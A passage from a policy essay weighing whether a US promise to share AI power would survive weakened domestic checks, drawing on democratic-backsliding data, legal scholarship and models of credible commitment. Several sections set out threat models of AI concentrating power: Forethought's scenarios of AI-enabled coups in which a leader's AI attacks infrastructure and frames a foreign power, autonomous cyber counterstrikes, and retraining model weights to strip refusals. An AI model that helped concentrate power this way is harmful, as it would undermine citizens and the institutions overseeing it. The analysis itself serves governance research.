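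The courts were poorly placed to check the deal because the company with the clearest right to sue wanted it. Congress acted, but late. Committees questioned Huang in the first week of December 2026, about a year after the H200 decision. Members of both parties were hostile, though much of their anger was about a separate matter, the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due before a Senate committee on 17 December. Senior Democrats on the two committees that write tax law have also opened an investigation, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. These inquiries have begun to show how the deal was made, and from January Democratic chairs will be able to use subpoenas to continue them.

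Congress may also claim a say over future sales. In July legislators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. As introduced, the act would let Congress review and block some chip exports to China, though a president could presumably veto a decision to block one. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the White House to soften or remove the provisions.

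A president could trade away the exclusive access promised to a partner country, even to a rival. The Nvidia deals also give some support to the idea that American companies with foreign customers would defend promises to foreigners. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter, the lawyer, led the campaign and spoke to officials several times a day. A company with that much influence might fight for partners that buy its chips, but it would have less reason to fight for poorer countries that expected subsidised access.

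### When a company refuses

Private companies build most frontier models, so they could refuse to help a president break a promise. Anthropic tested this kind of refusal in a 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, when it would not drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, for instance because an adversary could sabotage their products.

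Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California found that the designation did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. This is one of the more encouraging cases for anyone relying on American courts, because the judge examined a national security claim and rejected it. The case was easier to bring than one about a secret programme, because the company had a clear injury and had criticised the government openly.

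Even when a company is protected from retaliation, the Pentagon can reject its terms and buy from a competitor. The government can also use openly released models without the developer's consent. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives the example of officials who used Meta's Llama 2 to sort replies to an email sent to federal employees. Meta could not have prevented this, because anyone can download the model and run it. A company's refusal would therefore matter most if the country's lead depended on its models and no others were nearly as good, but a president would then also have the strongest motive to force it to comply.

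### Emergencies

Rozenshtein identifies five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. AI-enabled attacks could justify emergency powers more often. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone, whereas in the past it had to choose its cases. Messages tailored to each citizen could drown out critics. Secrecy could hide the decisions of systems that nobody fully understands. A system trained on the president's views could check the work of officials throughout the government. Rozenshtein argues that present or near-future AI would be enough, and none of this requires the president to replace officials with machines.

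Presidents already have emergency powers, some from the Constitution and others from statutes that take effect when a president declares an emergency. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025. Courts have usually deferred to presidents who invoke these powers, so in Rozenshtein's view the main limit has been that wars and crises eventually end. AI could remove that limit by making serious attacks on power grids, banks and water systems a constant threat. In one of his scenarios, a president responds to such an attack by monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one.

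Events since the lecture have partly contradicted this. Rozenshtein cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of the power, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down. The ruling against the National Guard deployment in Illinois also shows that judges do not always defer. But the Court decided the tariff case by asking which measures the law allowed, not whether the emergency was real, so a president could still use the same law to block exports to a partner.

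Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the measure, so in practice ending one takes two-thirds of each chamber. Rozenshtein suggests that declarations could lapse after 30 or 60 days. If renewal required Congress's consent, the president would need majorities in both chambers to continue an emergency, and either chamber could end it by doing nothing. This would shift a lot of power to Congress, so a president would probably veto the law that created it.

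### Secrecy and speed

Secrecy is a more serious problem for a promise not to use AI against other countries. Rozenshtein borrows the idea of a "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides the system from the public, most of Congress and often the courts. Even a committee that saw the records of an operation might not be able to tell why the system had chosen that operation.

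In Rozenshtein's main example, a foreign AI probes the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe within milliseconds, calculates that an attack is likely and strikes back under authority granted in advance. Within about three minutes, it has disrupted the other country's military networks and air defences. The president learns of the strike over breakfast, and congressional leaders hear about it later from television news.

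Such speed could remove much of the protection that strong checks give. If an act is over before any of them can respond, they can only punish it. In the simple model used earlier, the largest gain for which they can still deter the act then falls from 7 times the penalty to 0.875 times, even though no institution has become weaker.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, make a similar point about courts. An injunction works only if a judge can issue it before the harm occurs, and people who sue afterwards struggle to get compensation from the federal government. They also worry that abuses would be harder to expose. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system built to protect secrets would not speak up by default. They are mainly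 concerned with AI that takes over officials' work, but the effect would be similar if officials kept their jobs and never saw what the system was doing.

The grid example is a weaker guide to a decisive AI lead, because imposing one country's will on another would probably take longer than disabling an air defence network for a night and leave visible effects. The victim would have strong reasons to publicise the attack, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. Someone also had to write the instructions that let the system strike without asking, and Congress could demand to see those standing authorisations and restrict them by law while there was still time for debate. A president could withhold them, but refusing a specific request would warn Congress and, if members made the refusal public, foreign governments. Secrecy would help even less if a government withheld chips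 or computing capacity from its partners, because they would notice that nothing had arrived.

### Practical and constitutional limits

Rozenshtein claims that "the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." One person cannot follow the work of the executive branch's nearly three million employees, and officials may delay an order they dislike, misread it or never hear of it. Until now, even a president with complete legal authority over the branch could not have controlled it completely. AI could change this, because a system trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could review every memo and flag whatever departed from his views. The White House would periodically check a sample of the system's decisions with him to keep it accurate.

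Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, questioned this in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein. His example was a second American strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith doubted that any system built in the next three to five years could reliably predict that preference, since a president's preferences can be unstable or may not exist until someone asks. Officials who deliberate also discover facts that the president did not know, and a machine that only imitates him might miss those facts.

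In reply, Rozenshtein narrowed the claim. He said the system need only do better than today's busy and sometimes reluctant officials, and that it would help least with prominent decisions, which the president's advisers already watch closely. He argued that even a 10 percent increase in the president's power would matter a great deal to constitutional lawyers. Goldsmith found this version much more plausible, and agreed that AI would help the White House get information out of agencies and give them orders.

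AI would make little difference to a president's decision to break a promise to share AI power, because such a decision would be prominent. It would matter more in carrying the decision out. Withholding technology from dozens of countries might involve thousands of licences, contracts and access permissions. Today an official could keep part of the promise by quietly approving some of them, but an AI system that reviewed every approval would catch this.

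In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein focuses on the wrong change and expects a greater one to come from a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and advises the president. Most current restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. But Congress could refuse to fund such a model unless it recorded the president's questions and its answers. Congress can still attach conditions to money even where it can't make a president spend it, and this part of its spending power has held up best. The records would help investigators only after the fact, and a president could claim executive privilege, the right to keep some internal advice confidential.

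Rozenshtein's "always" is too strong for domestic policy. The Supreme Court's rulings on tariffs, the National Guard and citizenship all stopped policies that the executive could have carried out in practice. The claim is closer to the truth for foreign commitments. Courts and Congress have rarely prevented an exit, and in Woodward's account, the obstacle in 2017 was an adviser who removed a letter from a desk. If practical obstacles have protected foreign promises more than law has, AI could weaken that protection even with courts and committees as strong as they are now.

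### Exclusive access

A president could also use AI to weaken the checks themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about replacing soldiers and officials with machines that obey one person. But it also describes the danger of a few people having much more capable AI than everyone else, which doesn't depend on replacing anyone.

Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading company or a government takeover could reduce the number of frontier projects. The remaining developers may also restrict the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and military research, to a small group. A head of state could demand access on national security grounds, and staff would find it hard to refuse. Outsiders might not know how large the gap in capabilities was, because companies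 did not have to disclose what their internal models could do when Forethought published its report in April 2025.

A leader with this advantage could ask AI for help with the methods that Orbán and Erdoğan used. Forethought suggests that AI could find legal loopholes, plan the removal of checks in steps that are easy to deny, and design more persuasive campaigns. In one scenario, the leader's AI attacks the country's own infrastructure and frames a foreign power, which gives the leader an excuse for emergency powers. AI could also make backsliding more likely without advising the leader. It could unsettle politics by causing job losses and international tension. Cheap automated work could let a government enforce neglected laws against its opponents. A government that could fund itself with taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do.

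These arguments rely on analogies and invented scenarios, with no real case to support them. Forethought also assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in politics and strategy. The history of backsliding gives another reason for doubt, because leaders rarely lacked good advice. PiS had Hungary's example to copy but lacked the seats to do so. AI would probably help most where a leader was only slightly short of the votes or public support needed, since a better campaign or a cleverly drafted law could then be enough.

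The checks on a president also depend on who else can use strong AI models. Forethought accepts that wide access could let different groups keep one another in check. Opposition parties, judges and journalists with comparable models could also look for the loopholes and warn the public. Forethought therefore recommends sharing strong models with the legislature as well as the executive, buying government systems from several suppliers, and writing limits on use into contracts. It argues that governments cannot change such contracts on their own. The Anthropic dispute only partly supports this, because the government could not rewrite the company's terms but could try to punish it for insisting on them.

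The pending bills could widen the gap in access as well as narrow it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would see powerful models before the public did. Under either that bill or the MONITOR Act, the executive could delay a release on safety grounds while its own officials knew what the model could do. There may be good safety reasons for such a delay, but it would leave Congress less able to judge what the president could do with the models unless Congress also gave its own staff access to them and hired people able to test them.

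## Could the checks fail before or during an AI lead?

A country that accepts a promise to share AI power has to guess what American courts, legislators and officials will be like when a decisive lead arrives. That depends on how fast checks weaken, how often they recover and how soon the lead comes. Political scientists have measured how checks weakened and recovered in democracies over more than a century, but the timing of a lead can only be forecast, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades.

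### How fast checks can weaken

Executive aggrandizement has moved faster in the United States than in the best-known cases elsewhere, which gave other governments years of warning. Nord and colleagues compared the fall in the US Liberal Democracy Index since 2023 with earlier declines in other countries. A fall of the same size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight years under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten years each under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. Most of the American decline came in 2025.

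In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Carrier and Carothers (2025) compared the first seven months of Trump's second term with seven other cases. They found that Trump was moving faster than most of the other leaders, and against more institutions at once, but had done less lasting damage. The governments of Hungary and Poland rewrote the laws governing their courts. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won a legislative supermajority in 2021 and removed every judge on the constitutional court. Trump mostly denounced judges, worked around Congress and purged officials, because the American system makes it very hard to amend the constitution or restructure the courts.

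A later president could reverse much of this without a new law. But Carrier and Carothers wrote in August 2025, ten months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* that the Constitution gives the president control of most independent agencies. Only a later Court or a constitutional amendment can undo that ruling, so this part of the American decline is now about as hard to reverse as many of the changes in Hungary.

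### How often declines begin

A single fast case is little evidence of how likely another is. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counted every substantial decline that began in a democracy between 1900 and 2019. A decline qualified if V-Dem's electoral democracy index fell by at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.10 in total. Such declines began in 96 of the 4,374 country-years in which a democracy was not already declining, or about 2.2 percent a year. Since 1993 the rate has been 2.7 percent. If that rate applied to every democracy, each would have about a 20 percent chance of starting a substantial decline within eight years.

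Checks probably fail more often than these episodes occur, because the electoral index does not cover courts or legislative oversight, which usually weaken before elections do. A country can lose much of the protection that courts and legislatures provide without ever entering an episode.

An average over all democracies may, however, overstate the risk for a rich and old one. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States and found it extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. In an earlier summary for Good Authority, a political science site, he reported that no democracy had failed with an income per person above $22,000, or after surviving for 65 years. Using his model, he estimated that the annual risk in the United States was as high as almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century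 and has been much lower since. He warned that the exact figures depend on details of the model and that the pattern could change.

Treisman estimated the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship, but a promise to foreigners could lose its protection long before that. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, which summarizes his work, notes that an erosion in the quality of American democracy remained "quite plausible" even given his estimates.

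Age also seems to protect checks less well than it protects democracy itself. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, reports more than 100 statistical models of democratic erosion by elected leaders. A democracy's age did little to prevent this erosion, although older democracies had been almost immune to military coups in the twentieth century. Income inequality predicted erosion more consistently than average income did. Treisman's low estimate is therefore good evidence that the United States will keep holding elections that a president can lose, but weak evidence that its courts and Congress will stay strong between elections.

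Democracy can also decline in the leading country's allies. *Chips for Peace* relies on a group of democracies, whose joint pressure might help keep the United States to its word. Nord and colleagues added ten countries to their list of countries in decline in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom. If ten allies each independently faced the average risk of 2.7 percent a year, the chance that at least one would enter an episode of decline within eight years would be almost 90 percent. Rich allies probably face a lower risk, but a group of ten should still expect to lose the full support of one or two members.

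### How declines end

Boese and colleagues found that democracies rarely survive once they begin to decline. Of the 84 episodes of decline that had ended by 2019, only 19, or 23 percent, stopped short of breakdown. The average episode lasted 4.7 years, not counting years after democracy collapsed.

Other counts are less bleak. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, lists 24 democracies that have declined in recent decades, 12 of which became electoral autocracies, where elections are held but are not free and fair. An essay in the *Journal of Democracy*'s *Debate* on why democracies survive finds that, over the past century, democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Boese and colleagues include declines that ended in military coups and leave out those still under way. Kaufman's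 list consists mainly of democracies that elected leaders weakened from within, which makes it the better comparison for the United States, but some of the 12 survivors may yet break down.

Boese and colleagues also found that strong judicial constraints were associated with both avoiding a democratic decline and surviving one, while wealth was associated only with avoiding one. This is a correlation, and courts may have stayed strong because the threat to them was mild. Still, it is mildly encouraging for the United States, where V-Dem's experts lowered their score for judicial constraints far less than their score for Congress.

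### What recovery restores

Many declines in democracy reverse. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48 percent of declines since 1900, and 70 percent of those in the last 30 years, turned into recoveries. In 93 percent of these recoveries, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline began.

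These figures are less reassuring for a foreign partner than they sound, partly because they include declines in countries that were never democracies. Of the 44 recoveries that started from a democracy, 39 came only after democracy had briefly broken down. In those 39 cases, a partner would have had no reliable check for part of the episode, even though the country later counted as a success.

Successful recoveries have also begun early, within about four to six years of the start of the decline, or roughly one electoral cycle, according to a V-Dem policy brief. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after declining for more than a decade. V-Dem dates the start of the current American decline to 2024, so if this pattern holds, the November 2028 presidential election falls at the beginning of the most promising period.

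Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that most of these recoveries do not last. They looked only at countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, and asked whether each kept its restored level of democracy for five years. Before 1994 about four-fifths did. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

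The test is strict because a country fails it if its electoral index falls by more than 0.05 within five years, which can happen while its courts still work. Five of the 21 recent recoveries also ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to judge them. The finding is consistent with the high rate of recovery, because one study measures whether countries return to their old level and the other measures whether they stay there. Kaufman describes a relapse in the United States, where a recovery under President Biden gave way to a second and more damaging round of erosion after 2025.

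Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail: judges and officials whom the old government appointed stay in their posts, new leaders find they like the powers they have inherited, and foreign governments now put less pressure on leaders to restore democracy. Zambia is their main example of new leaders keeping old powers. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed on invented treason charges, won the presidency in 2021 and decriminalised criticism of the president. His government later obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime, and Nord and colleagues classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy again in 2025.

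The temptation to keep inherited powers is strongest where institutions are fragile, but it also exists in the United States. Whoever wins in 2028 will be able to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and to cite two pocket rescissions as precedent. A well-intentioned president could use both to carry out a popular programme, and even to honour a promise to share AI power, but the next president would inherit the same powers and might have other intentions.

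Poland's democratic recovery has been uneven. PiS lost its parliamentary majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December. Poland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index rose by 0.23 between 2022 and 2025, and V-Dem's experts judged that the government respected the constitution more and that the highest courts were more independent. But the score was still below its 2015 level. The Constitutional Tribunal, full of judges chosen by PiS, obstructed the government's attempt to free public broadcasting from party control. When Tusk's majority passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, President Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto power and the Tribunal itself to resist them. The presidency remained an obstacle after Karol Nawrocki, who was also backed by PiS, won it in June 2025.

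Tusk could have moved faster by ignoring the judges PiS had appointed. But Bianchi and colleagues point out that a government that breaks the law to restore the courts makes it easier for the next government to break it too.

A new government in a country like Poland might resume a broken sharing arrangement with a foreign partner within weeks, because that takes only a change of policy. It would take far longer to rebuild a court that could stop a later government from breaking the arrangement again.

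Hungary is a harder case, because Fidesz had the votes to change the constitution and PiS did not. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, uses V-Dem's data to date the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018. How much a successor to Fidesz can repair depends largely on the size of its majority. With two-thirds of the seats, it can rewrite the constitution by the same procedure that Fidesz used in 2011. With a bare majority, it cannot amend the constitution, and it faces a Constitutional Court that Fidesz filled and regulators on terms as long as nine years. Even the favourable outcome would leave foreign partners with a problem, because if one party can restore all the checks in a single term, another with as many seats can remove them again.

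Luck also matters. Williamson and colleagues paired five democracies that survived an aggrandizing leader with similar ones that did not, such as South Korea with Hungary. In every surviving democracy, the leader made serious mistakes, such as mismanaging the economy or tolerating corruption at the top, and then overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could remove them. The comparison covers only nine cases, but it suggests recoveries depend a good deal on mistakes that a more careful leader might have avoided.

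### When a lead might arrive

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060. Asking about the full automation of every occupation, instead of every task, moved the 50 percent date to 2116.

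Some forecasters expect much faster change. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by about the end of 2027.

None of these dates is a forecast of a decisive lead. A country could gain one from AI that can't do every task but is very good at, for instance, cyberattacks or weapons design. Or several countries could build superhuman systems within months of each other, leaving none with a decisive lead. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since, so its late dates deserve less weight now. A government deciding whether to rely on an American promise would be wise to consider timelines from about three to twenty years.

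### Before the promise, before the lead and during it

The damage from weak checks depends on when they weaken. If they are already weak when a president makes the promise, partners can see this and refuse the deal, ask for more in return or insist on safeguards that do not rely on American institutions. This would be partly true of any promise made in 2027, because independent agencies and inspectors general have already lost much of their protection. Visible weakness does relatively little harm, unless partners need the deal so badly that they accept it anyway.

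It is more dangerous for checks to weaken between the promise and the lead, because partners may already have given something up. They may have joined export controls against a rival, bought American systems or dropped their own AI projects. They can still leave before the lead arrives, but leaving gets harder every year, so the harm they suffer depends on how soon they notice that the checks are weakening.

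Once the lead exists, partners can no longer protect themselves by leaving. Past recoveries are also a poor guide to this period. If a decline takes about five years to turn around, a country could abuse its lead in the first or second year, long before its courts recovered. The leader might also be harder to remove. Forethought argues that AI could help a leader plan the removal of checks, and by the same reasoning it could help a leader avoid the blunders that Williamson and colleagues describe. Foreign pressure has helped some countries recover, but nobody could put much pressure on a country that dominated the rest.

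### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows how the timing of a lead interacts with decline and recovery. It treats all the checks as a single unit, either strong or weak. Each year, strong checks have a 5 percent chance of becoming weak, and weak checks have a 15 percent chance of becoming strong again. Both rates are invented. The 5 percent is higher than the 2.7 percent that Boese and colleagues found for declines in electoral democracy, because checks probably weaken more often than elections do. At 15 percent, a weak period lasts between six and seven years on average.

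Strong checks have a 66 percent chance of surviving eight years (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and therefore a 34 percent chance of failing at least once.

Some of those failures will have reversed by the eighth year. If w is the chance that the checks are weak in one year, the chance that they are weak in the next is

0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.85 × w.

If checks start strong, w rises from 0 to 5 percent after one year, 9 percent after two and 21 percent after eight. If they start weak, w falls from 100 percent to 38 percent after eight years.

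| Years until the lead | Strong checks fail at least once | Weak in the final year, if strong at the start | Weak in the final year, if weak at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 26% |

Which figure a partner should worry about depends on whether a breach can be undone. If the lead arrived early in the eight years and lasted, a government could commit a breach at any time in that period. If a single breach is also irreversible, the 34 percent is the relevant risk, because each period of weak checks is an opportunity. It would not help a country that had already lost its independence if the courts recovered later.

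If the partner can make up its losses from a breach later, the state of the checks in any given year matters more. A country that receives computing capacity every year loses some of it while American checks are weak, but deliveries can resume when the checks recover. It would face a 21 percent chance of weak checks in the eighth year. Over the whole period, it should expect a little more than one year of weak checks if they start strong, and about four and a half if they start weak.

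The 21 percent figure can also be right for an irreversible breach, if the breach becomes possible only in the eighth year. In that case, a failure of the checks that began and ended before the AI lead would do no direct harm, though it might show partners how little protection they had.

The table also shows that if the lead arrives in three years, checks that are weak today are about five times as likely as strong ones to be weak at that point. Their condition today makes almost no difference if the lead is twenty years away. A partner that expects a lead by 2030 should therefore look mainly at the condition of American institutions today, while one that expects it in the late 2040s should care more about how often such institutions fail and how well they recover.

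### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the yearly chance of recovery stays the same however long checks have been weak. V-Dem's evidence suggests that it shrinks over time and nearly disappears after ten years, as loyal appointees accumulate and opponents lose the means to compete. If the yearly chance were 7.5 percent instead of 15, the risk of weak checks in the eighth year would rise from 21 to 26 percent for a country that started with strong checks, and from 38 to 61 percent for one that started with weak checks. The case for relying on an American promise made now therefore depends heavily on how quickly American checks recover, and Bianchi and colleagues' evidence is most discouraging on that point.

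The rate of failure may not stay constant either, because a race for AI could itself become the reason for weakening the checks. A president could argue that a rival was about to overtake the country and that hearings, lawsuits and disclosure would let that happen. Existing emergency powers would give that argument legal force. If the yearly chance of failure were 5 percent for five years and then 15 percent for the last three, when the race was closest and the promise started to matter, strong checks would have a 52 percent chance of failing at least once and a 39 percent chance of being weak in the eighth year.

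From 2027 to 2034, most of the chance of a sudden change in the checks, for better or worse, falls around the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032 and the midterms of 2030 and 2034. If a lead arrived before January 2029, the president would be the one who held office when American checks weakened in 2025. A lead in 2030 would come under a president who has not yet been elected. Elections are the usual way such declines end, as in Poland and Brazil, but the current American decline also began with one, so a partner can't assume that an election will strengthen the checks.

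The most serious omission in this calculation is that it includes only one check. If the legislature, the courts and the civil service each followed the 5 and 15 percent rates independently, the chance that all three are weak in the eighth year would be 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 1 percent. If they always weakened and recovered together, it would be 21 percent, the same as for a single check.

The history of aggrandizement suggests that the true figure is closer to 21 percent than to 1 percent wherever one party can capture the legislature and then use it against the courts and the civil service. The United States has partly fit that pattern since 2025, because Congress has seldom resisted the president but the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against him. The same Court also removed most agency heads' protection from being fired, so even an independent court does not always keep the other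 checks strong.

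## Can a promise be built to survive weaker checks?

A country deciding whether to rely on an American promise to share AI power could ask whether the promise would hold if the US president controlled the agencies, Congress were passive, and officials were slow to obey court orders. If it would, the country has much less to fear from backsliding.

Patell and Guest list many ways to make a promise of restraint believable, but they do not ask how each would fare under those conditions. Most of the measures the government could adopt soon would fare badly.

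### Why an aggressive government would pay too

A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models obey published limits |
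| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party |

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive government would gain 40 by dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival will attack unless the government makes a sunk payment. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 50, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and leaves it free to gain the 40 later. An aggressive government would therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, so the payment would not help the rival tell them apart. Installments fail for the same reason, since the government owes them whatever it does with its lead.

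Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the government will want to do later. If breaking the promise costs more than 40, even an aggressive government keeps it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. But a pledge that ties hands relies on somebody to impose the cost afterwards. If checks are weak, voters, Congress and the courts may not do so, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country with a decisive lead. A deposit avoids this problem if it is large enough and the president cannot get it back.

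Rivals might accept less than this. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would be unsure whether a decisive lead was possible, whether the United States would gain one and whether it would misuse that lead. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, so a measure that held for only a few years could be enough to prevent a war.

### Measures inside the government

Patell and Guest's simplest institutional measure is to appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint. This does little when checks are weak, because the president can dismiss these leaders and the next president will choose others.

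The government could also restrict its own use of AI. Developers could add a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty to the specifications that describe how their models should behave. Agencies would audit any removal of this requirement, let few people use models without it, and change the specifications only through a public procedure. But a president who controls the agencies can have them rewrite their rules. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests.

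Other measures would give Congress more information. The Defense Department limits who may know about its most sensitive weapons by placing them in special access programs. For some of these programs, it can waive normal reporting and tell only the leaders and a few staff of the defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest tightening the rules on covert action. The president must normally report a covert action before it starts, but may report it afterwards "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. He can also keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by declaring that extraordinary circumstances continue. Congress could set a fixed deadline and abolish the 180-day exception.

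Better reporting would let more people object, though it would not make a passive Congress act. A single well-informed senator can make trouble for a president even when the majority does nothing. But the reform could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons would soon exist.

Patell and Guest's last institutional measure is to require the president to consult Congress before using force. This requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, over a week. It would not have covered a three-minute AI attack that put no soldiers in the field. Even with better wording, enforcement would depend on Congress and the courts, which could not stop the war with Iran in 2026.

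### Limits built into machines

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas rely less on officials. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be able to inspect it and check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and it would have to be impossible for either side to fool them about whether an attack had taken place. A missile that disables itself in another country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

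Under automatic degradation, sensors that detected an American first strike would trigger a mechanism to lock or destroy valuable American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. A false alarm could do great damage, and a government might escape the penalty by building new systems without the mechanism.

A related proposal would put the limits in AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, attached to each chip, that could block forbidden computations. It would accept new rules only if every member of a group of major states had signed them electronically, so an American president could not rewrite the rules alone. A country that made its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time and give others a chance to react.

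Such a system would be hard to trust. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the casing around each chip would have to resist tampering by highly motivated states. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a country slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. A country that secretly found a flaw could also free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving everyone else bound. The technology might need several more years of development, so it may come too late if a lead emerges by 2030.

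| Measure | Who or what enforces it | Does it hold if domestic checks are weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Voters, Congress and foreign opinion | Barely |
| Restrained appointees | The president who keeps them in office | No |
| Rules for the government's use of AI | Agencies | No |
| Fuller reporting to Congress | Members who receive the reports | Partly, if someone who knows objects |
| War powers reform | Congress and the courts | No |
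| Deposit abroad | The foreign holder | Yes, if it is large and in place early |
| Active shields | The design of the weapons | Yes, if rivals can inspect them |
| Automatic degradation | A built-in trigger | Yes, if the president cannot remove it |

### A pact that the weaker side can enforce

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement that needs no court. Two countries are racing towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to whoever reaches it first. Their research produces smaller discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, the agreement ends permanently.

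The laggard, rather than a court, enforces the promise by threatening to resume racing. The leader keeps sharing because it might lose the breakthrough in a race, and a race would cause more accidents.

A simplified example shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose that the difference between winning and losing is worth 100 to each country, and that a race costs each of them an extra 5. Sharing gives the laggard technology worth 20 and costs the leader 20 in lost advantage. If q is the laggard's chance of winning a race, then

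the laggard keeps the pact if 20 ≥ 100q − 5, and

the leader keeps it if 20 ≤ 100q + 5.

Both conditions hold only if q is between 0.15 and 0.25.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Least the laggard accepts | Most the leader gives | Result when sharing is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35 | 45 | The laggard races |
| 20% | 15 | 25 | Both keep the pact |
| 10% | 5 | 15 | The leader stops sharing |
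| 2% | 0 | 0 | The laggard would not race anyway, so the leader shares nothing |

In one of Stafford and Trager's own examples, the laggard abandons the pact if it is one discovery behind, both sides keep it at a gap of two, and the leader abandons it at three or more. But if accidents in the laggard's research would hurt the leader badly enough, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is. Higher stakes can also help the pact survive. If winning were worth 200 in the simplified example, a leader facing a laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning would give as much as 25, and the pact would hold.

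Paying a laggard to stop its research sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind. Its chance of winning might drop from 20 percent to 10 and then to 2, at which point the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing before it is too late, and a leader that expects this may never start paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing remains believable.

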